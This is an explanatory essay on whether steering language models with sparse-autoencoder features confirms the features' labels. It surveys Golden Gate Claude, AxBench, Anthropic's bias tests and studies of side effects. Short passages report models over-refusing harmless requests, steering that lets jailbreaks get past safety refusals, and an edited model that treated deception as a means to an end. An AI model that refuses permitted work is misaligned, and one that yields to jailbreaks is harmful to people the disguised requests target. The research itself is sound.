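When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic then put a steered version, Golden Gate Claude, online for 24 hours, and it brought the bridge into conversations about almost anything. A feature for transit infrastructure had a milder effect at 5 times its maximum. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model answered "Walk" without steering, but suggested walking across the bridge with the feature clamped.

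Neither feature was active on these prompts before the intervention. The team had written the labels only from texts that activate the features, so it was still an untested prediction that pushing the model's activations along the same directions would produce bridges.

The team turned the code-error feature both up and down. When they clamped it to a large positive value on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the bug. When they added ">>>", which marks a new line of code, the model rewrote the code correctly. The team warns that this rewriting depended on details of the prompt.

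The negative result is especially useful because the feature normally fires on bugs, so turning it down tests something the model was actually doing. But a large negative value does more than remove the feature. It also pushes strongly away from errors, which might hide a bug that the model had also detected in other ways. If setting the feature to zero had hidden the bug, that would have been better evidence that the model relied on this feature to notice it.

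A more precise demonstration used a feature that fires on functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. When the team switched the feature on for code that did no addition, the model added numbers anyway. The error matched the feature's label, and such a specific error is less likely to happen by accident than a change of subject.

Templeton and colleagues also compared seven features with steering vectors made by a method that takes less compute. For each concept, they took the model's average activity on one or two texts that contain it and subtracted the average on texts that don't. These vectors steered about as well as the features in two cases and failed in five, including the one for code errors. The researchers tuned the steering strength by hand and don't claim that the comparison would hold with more examples. Still, it suggests that finding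 a direction for code errors isn't trivial, because this obvious method failed to find one.

### How strong is a push?

Templeton and colleagues express steering strength as a multiple of the feature's highest activation in the SAE's training data, and usually tried values between −10 and 10. Interesting effects typically required values that the feature never reaches without steering. They suspect this is because they changed only one feature at a time, while in ordinary text several related features are active together. When a feature was set to around 100 times its maximum, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token forever.

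Other researchers use different units. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), for example, clamps hazard features to one or two times their average activation in cases where a hazard was correctly identified. None of these units shows how large the push is for the model as a whole, which requires comparing it with the length of the residual stream vector.

Suppose that the push is $r$ times as long as the vector and at right angles to it, which is nearly true for most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. By Pythagoras, the new vector is $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ times as long as the old one, and it has turned by the angle whose tangent is $r$. A push of half the vector's length gives

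$$\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.12, \qquad \arctan(0.5) \approx 27^\circ$$

so the vector becomes 12% longer and turns by 27 degrees.

The turn matters more than the extra length, because the model's rescaling removes the extra length and shrinks the original content to make room for the push:

| Push relative to the vector | Extra length | Turn | Original content after rescaling | Pushed direction after rescaling |
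|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 6° | 99.5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 27° | 89% | 45% |
| 1 | 41% | 45° | 71% | 71% |
| 3 | 216% | 72° | 32% | 95% |
| 10 | 905% | 84° | 10% | 99.5% |

The percentages in the two right-hand columns are lengths relative to the rescaled vector, so they don't sum to 100. At 0.5, the vector keeps most of its information about the text, alongside a strong contribution from the added feature. At 10, almost none of that information is left at that layer, and the next parts of the model receive nearly the same vector at every token, so it is not surprising that the model repeats itself.

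### The Eiffel Tower in Llama

A later experiment tried to build an open version of Golden Gate Claude, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Eiffel Tower. At layer 15, about halfway through the model, the experimenters found one clear Eiffel Tower feature, whose highest recorded activation was 4.77. Multiplying that by 10, as was done for the bridge feature, would have given a steering strength of about 48, roughly three times the length of the whole vector at that layer. Strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

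Claude wasn't necessarily unusually robust. If the bridge feature's maximum was only a twentieth of the vector's length, 10 times the maximum was a push of half that length. Anthropic didn't publish the figures needed to check.

The experimenters tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts and had a judge model rate the replies from 0 to 2 on each of AxBench's three scales. Low strengths changed nothing. The best results came at a strength of about half the vector's typical length, or about twice the feature's maximum. Above that, replies turned into strings like "E E E E E".

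The useful range of steering strengths was narrow and varied by prompt. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it mentioned the tower at 11 but showed no obvious effect at 8, and no single strength worked for both prompts.

The experimenters tested the best strength on 400 other prompts. The steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Each reply's overall score, the harmonic mean of its three ratings, averaged 0.44, against 1.67 for an unsteered model instructed to mention the tower. A reply with no zero ratings has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so at least 56% of the steered replies scored zero on one or more of the ratings.

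Clamping worked better than adding because it made the tower appear more often without lowering the other two ratings. Clamping may prevent the build-up that occurs when the model reads its own mentions of the tower, or it may make up for other features that suppress the concept. AxBench had found the opposite on Gemma models, so neither operation is better in general.

The experimenters also reduced repetition and improved fluency by making the sampling less random and penalizing tokens the model had already used. These settings are sensible for a chatbot, but a causal test has to use them for the unsteered model too. Otherwise, part of the difference between the steered and unsteered replies will come from the sampling.

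They then tried steering several Eiffel Tower features at once, first two and then eight, from layers 11 to 23. An automatic search looked for the best combination of strengths. The overall score barely rose, and the tower appeared slightly less often. Templeton and colleagues suspect that single features need extreme values because the features that usually activate with them are missing. If so, steering several together should have helped more. The test isn't decisive, since the features were mostly in different layers and steering at layer 11 may already activate the tower features in later layers. The ratings were also noisy enough that the search may have missed better settings.

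### What a re-examination could reproduce

Ronge and colleagues tested Anthropic's claims on an open model and reported in January 2026 that the basic procedure works. Their main example was a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly the closer a sentence was to the topic. Steering with a coefficient of 2 changed the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee. With a coefficient of −2, the model continued a sentence about a Swedish breakfast with "100% natural" instead of "100% Arabica coffee".

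Steering also worked with some abstract features. Turning up a feature for regret and sadness made the model continue "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a melancholy story. Turning up one for phrases like "would have" filled an explanation of photosynthesis with hypotheticals.

Other features did not do what their labels predicted:

| Label | Coefficient | What happened |
|---|---|---|
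| Tennis and related terms | 1 | The favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer |
| Tennis and related terms | 2 | The favourite sport became tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | 5 | The favourite drink became coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 6 and 8 | Hot tea came first, then coffee; at 8 the grammar began to fail |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | 2, 5 and 10 | The example of a bird changed from a hummingbird to an American robin |
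| References to coffee | −20 | A sentence about a funeral avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | −10 | A sentence about photography lost the word "exposure" |

In the coffin and photography cases, the problem is more the label than the feature. The feature labeled "coffee" also fires on "coffin", and suppressing it suppressed both words, so its activations and effects agree. It is a feature for the letters "coff", and steering was useful here because it exposed the wrong label. Similarly, a feature labeled "Morocco" fires on "morsel" and "morals".

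The tennis, tea and pigeon cases are harder to explain, but each is only weak evidence. Ronge and colleagues show single 70-token continuations, produced with some randomness and one fixed seed, so any disturbance might have changed baseball to soccer. A robin is also arguably an "airborne topic", so it's hard to tell from the label what should have happened. Ronge and colleagues looked for counterexamples and don't estimate how common they are. They reasonably argue that a method meant for safety shouldn't have failures that a quick search can find, but this doesn't settle whether the typical feature is more like "coffee" or "pigeons".

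They also point out that a steering strength can be harmless without being useful. Anthropic had reported a range of strengths that leaves the model's general abilities intact, but steering a feature that does nothing would also leave them intact.

### Does a stronger push give more of the same?

The change from baseball to soccer to tennis may look erratic, but even a perfectly linear model could produce it. Suppose that a push raises the logit of each token $z$ by $m_z$ for every unit of strength. The probabilities are then

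$$p_z(\alpha) \propto e^{\ell_z + \alpha m_z}$$

where $\ell_z$ is the logit without steering. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} \log p_z = m_z - \bar m(\alpha)$$

Here $\bar m(\alpha)$ is the average of the $m$ values, weighted by the current probabilities. A token's probability rises as long as its $m_z$ is above this average. But the average keeps rising, because the tokens that gain the most probability get more weight in it. So most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall, and only the token with the largest $m_z$ keeps gaining.

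With invented numbers, let the starting logits be 5 for baseball, 3 for soccer and 0 for tennis, and let each unit of strength add 0, 3 and 5:

| Strength | Baseball | Soccer | Tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 1% |
| 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 27% | 73% |
| 4 | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Soccer wins at a strength of 1 because it gains from the push and started well ahead of tennis. Tennis overtakes it later.

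Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simplified language model in which every concept is a separate set of tokens. Their steering vector is the average activity on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. As steering strength increases, the probabilities of tokens outside the concept peak before those of tokens in it. This suggests a useful middle range, in which the unrelated tokens are already fading and the output hasn't yet collapsed onto a few words. The strength at which a token peaks also varies by prompt, which is consistent with the Eiffel Tower experiment. They found the same rise and fall in experiments on eleven language models. The proof doesn't cover SAE features, or the later layers when steering is applied at a middle layer.

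A test at one strength can therefore mislead in either direction. Someone who tried the tennis feature only at strength 1 would reject a label that looks right at strength 2. It is better to report results across the full range of strengths, from no effect to breakdown. The steering grids of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen do this, and in some of them high strength changes the style of the reply.

### One direction, four tasks

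Predictable steering depends on Olah's two conditions for linear representations, which are that concepts combine by addition and that a vector's length represents a concept's intensity. Olah wrote in Anthropic's July 2024 update that if these conditions failed, it would be "back to the drawing board" for much of the field.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) argues against both. Hewitt trained his steering vectors by gradient descent instead of taking them from an SAE. He adjusted each vector until the model became more likely to give the desired kind of reply, with a penalty to limit other changes to its predictions. One of his four tasks is negative sentiment. For example, when asked for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, the steered model should write something that a judge model rates as negative.

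In his first experiment, he trained a single direction $v$ together with four lengths. Adding $\alpha_1 v$ steers the model for the first task only, adding $\alpha_2 v$ steers it for the second only, and so on. Lengthening the vector therefore changes which behaviour it produces, rather than intensifying one behaviour such as negative sentiment.

In his second experiment, he trained one vector, $v_1$, that steers for one task and another, $v_2$, that steers for a different task. If concepts combined by addition, $v_1 + v_2$ would steer for both tasks. Instead, it steers for an unrelated third task.

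An obvious objection is that these vectors are unnatural. Gradient descent will find strange directions if someone asks for them, and they may have little in common with the features that a model uses. Some simple arithmetic makes the objection more concrete. Suppose that the model chooses whichever kind of reply has the highest score, and that every push changes the scores by plain addition:

| Push | Task A | Task B | Task C | Usual reply | Winner |
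|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Usual reply |
| $v_1$ | 5 | −5 | 3 | 4 | Task A |
| $v_2$ | −5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | Task B |
| $v_1 + v_2$ | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | Task C |

Everything in this invented table is linear, yet adding a vector for A to a vector for B steers for C, because each vector contains some C whose effect shows only when the two are added. The first experiment could work similarly, with one task overtaking another as the push grows, like soccer and tennis. On this view, Hewitt's vectors are mixtures of several concepts, and the concepts may still behave linearly. Hewitt instead attributes his results to highly nonlinear processing in the later layers, which could also produce them.

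Hewitt anticipated the objection about naturalness, and he sees no reason to call a direction from an SAE, or a difference between two averages, more natural than a trained vector. He argues that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He accepts that a precise definition of "natural" may exist, but he thinks anyone who considers the distinction important should supply one and show that it excludes his counterexamples.

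His reply is convincing about the burden of proof. The mixture explanation protects the hypothesis only if researchers can tell a mixture from a pure concept, and they may be unable to tell that a vector that steers well for A also contains C. SAE features could have the same problem. Duan's measurements give some reason to suspect this, because the same small push changed the logits quite differently from text to text.

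But Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so his experiments show that they exist but not that they are common. He agrees that some directions may be truly linear. Results about trained vectors also may not carry over to SAE features, because a vector and a feature for the same concept can have little to do with each other. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE features in a small Gemma model, using four steering methods and five layers. The SAE feature for the same concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not reliably better than chance.

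Researchers can check a particular SAE feature for both problems. They can raise its strength in small steps and see whether the reply keeps showing the labelled concept until the text becomes incoherent. They can also steer two features separately and then together, and see whether the combined reply shows both concepts. Hewitt similarly advises researchers to expect the network to respond to any intervention in complicated ways, and to put their effort into evaluating the output.

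## Measuring whether the output changed as predicted

Steering with a feature usually changes the output somehow, so a change supports the feature's label only if it is the one the label predicts. Before steering, researchers should therefore write down the change they expect and decide which prompts to use, how to recognise the change and what result would count against the label.

### What to decide before steering

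For a feature labelled "coffee", one could reasonably predict that turning it up will make more replies mention coffee. A prediction should include the direction of the change. The label "gender bias awareness", from a study described below, would fit a model that becomes either more or less biased about gender, so either result could be counted as a success.

The prompts have to allow replies that could naturally include the concept. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, point out that unicorns have no natural place in the solution to an integral, so they wrote 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" They regard their results as a kind of upper bound, because it is easy to work a topic into such replies. Questions with one right answer are still useful for checking what steering damages.

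The simplest way to check for the predicted change is to search the output for a word. Bhalla and colleagues did this for ten topics, such as yoga, chess and snow. A word search works for concrete topics, but nonsense can also pass. When they steered towards religious language, a model replied that the piano "is actually a Christian Muslim". They therefore had a language model rate the coherence of each reply, and compared its ratings with human ratings of 100 outputs from each of four models. The correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.94, with the lowest for GPT-2, the oldest model.

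Fluency can also be measured automatically. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists perplexity (how improbable the text is according to a language model) and the variety of two- and three-word sequences, which drops when a reply repeats itself. According to the survey, fluent replies under one intervention don't guarantee fluent replies under another, since the layer and other settings may differ. A model can also write fluently even when the intervention has damaged it in other ways.

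Researchers check for side effects on unrelated abilities by running the steered model on standard tests, ideally at several strengths and alongside a matched random direction. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) does this for a vector that makes a small model rely more on the text in its prompt. At a strength of 20, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 42.3% to 40.0%. The drop was within the margin of error, and the random direction had a comparable effect. Steering also shifted the next-token probabilities, about sixteen times as much at a strength of 40 as at 10. The random direction shifted them 54–60% as much as the vector did at every strength, so a large shift is poor evidence that a vector carries a particular concept.

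Finally, researchers have to decide what would count as failure. The coffee feature might fail if, at every strength that keeps the text fluent, fewer than a fifth of the replies mention coffee. Without the condition about fluency, a model that repeated "coffee" forever would pass. Deciding in advance how to count near misses, such as tea, also helps.

### Anthropic's test of 29 features

In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues used benchmarks to measure whether features do what their labels suggest. Anthropic had earlier relied on a few examples. The team chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics, and ran the same tests on all of them, which let them measure effects on topics that a feature's label doesn't mention.

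The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers nine kinds of social bias, and with questions that ask for opinions on abortion and immigration. They measured general abilities with MMLU and with PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge.

The team first looked for steering strengths that leave general abilities intact, testing nine strengths between −20 and 20. Accuracy on MMLU was highest between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the team, and PubMedQA gave a similar result. But with only nine strengths tested, the limits for individual features could differ by several units without the test detecting it.

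The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for the gender-bias-awareness feature. The model was asked to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered six completions, one with "he" and the others with "she" or "her". At a steering strength of 5, it wrote "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it talked about elementary-school teachers and never completed the sentence.

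Within the range from −5 to 5, several features had the effect one would expect, but there were also large effects on other topics:

| Feature | Effect of raising it from −5 to 5 | Did the label predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | Anti-abortion answers up 50% | Yes |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers down 47% | Yes |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-immigration answers down from 25% to almost none | Yes |
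| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers changed by 3.9% | Yes, but the effect is small |
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6% | No |
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias up 10% | Unclear |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias up 13% | No |

The pro-life feature thus affected answers about immigration over five times as much as the immigration feature did. Yet the pro-life feature doesn't seem to fire on texts about immigration.

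The gender result is hard to score because the feature's automatic label came from the topic of the texts that activate it, so it didn't indicate whether bias should rise or fall. Anthropic counts the result as an on-target effect and suggests that the model may have emphasised gender too much. If the team had predicted less bias, the result would have contradicted them, and if they had predicted only that gender bias would change, it would have given their prediction only weak support.

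Steering with a feature for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which the team interprets as neutrality. A model that picked one of two answers at random would also reach 50%. The intact MMLU scores make a general breakdown unlikely, but the model may still have been guessing on this topic.

The most encouraging results came from two features for balance. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature from 0 to 5 lowered the overall BBQ bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without making the model less accurate on BBQ. Steering with a feature for neutrality and impartiality also lowered bias in all nine categories, but it slightly reduced accuracy. Many BBQ questions can't be answered from the text, and the correct choice is "can't tell". Steering towards neutrality may make the model choose that option more often, even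 when the text does contain the answer.

The team lists several limitations. They studied 29 features out of millions, and multiple-choice tests capture only part of a model's behaviour. They estimated each probability from ten sampled answers, which made the results noisy. They steered the question as well as the answer. Testing 29 features against 11 kinds of bias also gives 319 combinations, so the most striking side effects stand out partly because they are the largest of many noisy results.

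Anthropic found a disconnect between the contexts in which a feature fires and the behaviour it produces, and saw no inherent reason why the two should match. It also concluded that steering with features may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, because a single feature can shift the model's answers on several topics.

### Prompts have side effects too

The team also tried influencing the answers with ordinary instructions. They wrote five prompts on abortion, from strong support for abortion rights to strong opposition, and measured the effect on both topics:

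| View in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13% | 41% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 13% | 16% |
| Mixed feelings | 47% | 34% |
| Generally against abortion | 83% | 51% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68% | 48% |

The model gave three times as many anti-immigration answers when told to be generally against abortion as when told to be generally for abortion rights, though the prompts don't mention immigration. This makes the pro-life feature's effect on immigration less surprising. The model may have learned that people who oppose abortion often oppose immigration too. If so, a feature that faithfully represents the pro-life view could shift answers on both. The feature still had an effect beyond what was predicted from its label, but the prediction may have been too narrow.

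One way to improve the prediction is to measure how a prompt about the same concept changes the output, then check whether steering the feature changes it similarly. This method has limits because prompts can have erratic effects. The strongest anti-abortion prompt produced fewer anti-abortion answers than the milder one, and the strongest prompt for abortion rights raised anti-immigration answers to 41%.

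### Prompting against steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison. The researchers took 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features. For each concept, they steered the model at 14 strengths on ten everyday instructions. They chose the best strength on five of the instructions and tested it on the other five. A judge model rated each reply for concept, instruction and fluency, the three ratings that make up the overall score.

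The benchmark has a second task, detection, which measures how well a method recognises texts that contain the concept. These are the averages for some of the methods:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
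| Difference between average activities | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |

On average, prompting steered better than every other method. SAE features scored lower than the difference between two averages, a vector that takes very little computing and had mostly failed in Anthropic's 2024 comparison. The two SAE rows also show that better detection does not necessarily bring better steering. When Wu and colleagues picked the feature that best recognised the concept, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering became slightly worse.

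An average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the replies steered with SAE features scored zero on at least one rating, since any reply without a zero gets an overall score of at least 1. The average doesn't show which rating was zero, and this matters for a causal test. *Steering LLMs?*, a reply to AxBench by Jørgensen and Hansen, includes an example with a "China" feature. When asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the steered model recommended sights in Beijing. The judge gave 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction, so the overall score was 0. The reply doesn't answer the question, but it is good evidence that the label "China" describes what the feature does. To test a label, researchers therefore need the concept rating separately, with the fluency rating as a check that the text hasn't become incoherent.

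Even the concept rating can be wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen found several replies that the judge model rated zero although they contained the concept or something close to it. With a "Spain" feature, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish. With a "cavalry" feature, it replaced the chicken in "The chicken is ready to eat" with a horse. With an "ornithology" feature, it described Walt Disney as a plain little bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. Students in a trial also rated replies somewhat more generously than the judge did, but the trial was too small to establish a bias.

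### Better labels, better steering

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that SAEs scored poorly partly because of the labels. Neuronpedia's automatic labels often describe particular tokens and miss broader ideas. Bhalla and colleagues suspected the same problem with a feature labelled as references to coffee, which sometimes turned out to represent beans.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested this in May 2026 by replacing the automatic labels with the tags people gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature fired. If the share exceeded a threshold, they predicted that the post had a certain tag, such as "baseball". They kept the feature-tag pairs that gave the best predictions, required at least 50 posts per tag, and dropped features with very low output scores.

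Features chosen this way steered far better than AxBench's SAE features. On Gemma-2-9B, the features from several forums roughly matched LoRA's AxBench score of about 0.6, while AxBench's SAE features scored 0.14–0.19. The researchers also steered with 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels, and these scored about as poorly as the SAE features in AxBench, so a more lenient judge is unlikely to explain the improvement. Leaving out the output score made little difference, so most of the gain came from matching features to tags.

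Prompting still had the higher overall score, and it also improved with the new labels, possibly because they were simpler. But on the concept rating alone, the gap between steering and prompting had mostly closed. This result is more relevant to a causal test because it means the selected features usually did what their labels predicted.

Jørgensen and Hansen's results don't show that the typical feature changes the output as predicted, because they kept only the best matches, and tags tend to be concrete topics that are easy to mention in a reply. They tuned the procedure on seven forums at one layer, but it also worked at a layer they hadn't used for tuning. They didn't manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

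### What losing to a prompt means

Prompting has so far clearly worked better than steering with SAE features for controlling what a model says. Asking a chatbot to talk about baseball, for example, also needs no access to the model's internals. Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting is hard to match because developers train these models to follow instructions. They call feature steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage". That damage makes steering less useful in products, but steering can still help researchers confirm a label.

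A causal test, unlike a product, is meant to show whether one particular direction has the effect its label predicts. A prompt can't show this, because it changes many features at once. Even a feature that represents baseball perfectly could produce worse replies when steered than the instruction "mention baseball" does, because steering changes that feature without the others that normally accompany it.

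Prompting also helps researchers interpret a failed steering test. A successful prompt shows that the model can express the concept and the judge can recognise it. If steering still fails on the same instructions at every reasonable strength, the problem is probably the feature, its label or the way the researchers steered. If the prompt fails too, the steering result means very little, because the task may be too hard for the model or the judge.

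Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and finetuning, on a wider range of side effects. They averaged the loss relative to the unsteered model across eleven measures, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to attacks. Some recent steering methods expressed the concept more clearly than prompting, but all of these also had larger side effects. Both the expression of the concept and the side effects generally grew with steering strength.

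At low strengths, steering sometimes had the side effect of improving an unrelated score, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If any small disturbance could have produced the gain, steering the opposite way should have helped too. Yang and colleagues therefore suspect that the directions also carry other concepts.

### Three kinds of specificity

Specificity here means that steering changes only the intended behaviour. (Anthropic uses the same word for labels, to describe whether the labelled concept is present when a feature fires.) *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means closely related behaviour stays the same. Robust specificity means this related behaviour stays the same even on unusual prompts, including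 attacks.

For a coffee feature, general specificity would mean that the model can still do arithmetic after steering. Control specificity might mean that it can still answer a question about tea, and robust specificity might mean that it can do so in Korean or when the question is oddly worded.

Goyal and Daumé tested four models that refuse too many harmless requests, such as one about making a realistic prop knife for a play. They used five kinds of steering vectors, but no SAE features, to make the models refuse less. The related behaviour to preserve was refusing harmful requests. To test robustness, they put jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safeguards, in front of harmful requests. The table shows the results for a method that is specifically designed to leave justified refusals alone:

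| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | +0.09 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | +0.07 | −0.02 | +0.05 | −0.12 |
| Llama, 3 billion | +0.28 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +0.09 | 0.00 | +0.04 | −0.10 |

With steering, the larger Llama model's safety with jailbreaks fell from 0.55 to 0.30, even though the first three columns of results looked almost perfect. Goyal and Daumé suggest this happened because jailbreaks make a harmful request look like a harmless one inside the model, so a push towards answering harmless requests also makes the model answer disguised harmful ones.

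Most earlier work would have missed this. Of twelve benchmarks and methods reviewed, eight checked fluency or general performance, two checked closely related behaviour, and none checked whether that behaviour held up under unusual prompts.

Testing in other languages can also expose damage that an English-only test would underestimate. Yang and colleagues chose steering strengths using English instructions, then tested them on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. With a vector based on the difference between average activations, the smaller Gemma model expressed the concept about as well in the other languages as in English. But the loss in relevance to the instruction more than doubled, from 0.27 to 0.61 on the two-point scale, as did the loss in fluency, from 0.26 to 0.58.

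### When a refusal feature is turned up

Goyal and Daumé found that general abilities mostly survived, but they don't always survive steering with SAE features. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They looked at the features that fired while it refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, turned up the candidates one at a time, and chose the one that increased refusals most reliably.

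| Measure | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58% | 91% | 96% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6% | 41% | 68% |
| MMLU | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83% | 70% | 36% |

The refusals rose as predicted, and it isn't very surprising that the model also refused more harmless requests. The loss of knowledge and mathematical ability is surprising. O'Brien and colleagues found that the model answered test questions incorrectly rather than refusing them, and that on MMLU it became much more likely to choose option C. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so little of the model's measured knowledge was left at the higher setting.

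To find out whether only the refusal feature lowered test scores, the researchers also steered with a feature for Western philosophy. The model brought up philosophy where it didn't belong, as predicted, and its test scores fell in a similar way, sometimes by more than with the refusal feature. In one reply, it claimed that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In a smaller experiment, steering Llama 3.1 8B also increased refusals and lowered test scores, so the drop in scores wasn't limited to one model.

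The choice of layer may have contributed to the damage. O'Brien and colleagues steered after the sixth layer, where their SAE had the lowest training loss, and Ronge and colleagues had found that steering in early layers tends to make the output chaotic. The refusal feature passed a test of its label even though steering it made the model much worse at answering questions. Duan's forecasts might help identify features with broad side effects, but they don't predict which abilities will decline.

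### Scores that hide what changed

Sometimes the intended score improves for the wrong reason. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compares the effects of steering to reduce social bias in pretrained and finetuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the finetuned ones. The overall scores did not show this difference.

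An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model chooses between a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped one and an unrelated one, and that the bias score is the share of stereotyped answers among the first two kinds:

| Out of 100 answers | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | Unrelated | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 50 | 30 | 20 | 62.5% |
| Steering reduces stereotypes | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
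| Steering removes unrelated answers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |

Both kinds of steering bring the score to a balanced 50%, but in the bottom row the model gives as many stereotyped answers as before. Reporting the count for each kind of answer would reveal this. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* hypothesises that finetuning confines a model's activity to fewer directions, which makes unrelated behaviours harder to separate.

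*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a similar problem in multilingual mathematics. Removing language-specific activity from a model raised the share of correct answers, but mostly in cases where the model stopped replying in the requested language. The intervention with the highest accuracy produced fewer replies that were both correct and in the right language. Detecting this requires checking both conditions on each reply, because the two separate averages could look acceptable even if few replies met both.

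These measures cover only effects that someone thought of in advance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes an automatic search for unexpected effects that generates and tests hypotheses about how a model's replies have changed. The interventions in its case studies alter the model's parameters, but the approach could also work for steering. After researchers edited some of a model's knowledge, the search confirmed an average of 41 differences on one set of test statements. The edited model sometimes added promotional content or hate speech, and was more likely to treat deception as a means to an end. Scores based on a single answer token detected almost none of these changes.

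## Controls, and what a passed test leaves unproved

The label "coffee" could still be wrong for a feature even if turning that feature up makes a model mention coffee. Any push of that size might unsettle the model and bring out common topics, or many other features might have the same effect. The label might be so loose that it would also fit a feature in a network with random parameters. The feature might also be an accident of how one dictionary was trained. Researchers can test these explanations with, respectively, matched random directions, other features at equal strength, a randomised model, and dictionaries trained from other starting points.

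### What counts as an equal push

An experimenter makes a matched random direction by drawing a random vector and scaling it to disturb the residual stream as much as the feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen check the match by measuring the steered vector's length relative to the original and the cosine between the two. In Qwen3-1.7B, steering with one of their features made the vector 1.57 times as long, with a cosine of 0.64. For 50 random directions, the averages were 1.58 and 0.64.

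Matching is easy to get wrong when several features are steered together. Three directions of length 1 at right angles add up to a vector of length 1.73, so the same coefficient pushes the model much further than it would with one feature. For three of the Qwen features, which point in slightly similar directions, the length was 1.91.

Steering along random directions also damages the output. At the strength above, it made the model's vocabulary about a third less varied than without steering, and 8.5% of replies broke down by the usual automatic criteria. Unrelated features are a stricter control. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted five sets of three such features, at nearly the same total strength, an average of 23% of replies broke down. This is plausible because later layers respond to directions the model uses and may respond little to a random one. A feature that has more effect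 than random directions may therefore only be one the model uses, whether or not its label is correct.

### A disclaimer that became philosophy

Most steering tests try one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treat such a test as one cell in a grid, where the columns are strengths and the rows are a single feature, several features together, and matched random directions. They filled in these grids for Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using features that were more active when the models answered introspective questions (such as "what fascinates you?") than when they explained recipes or car repairs.

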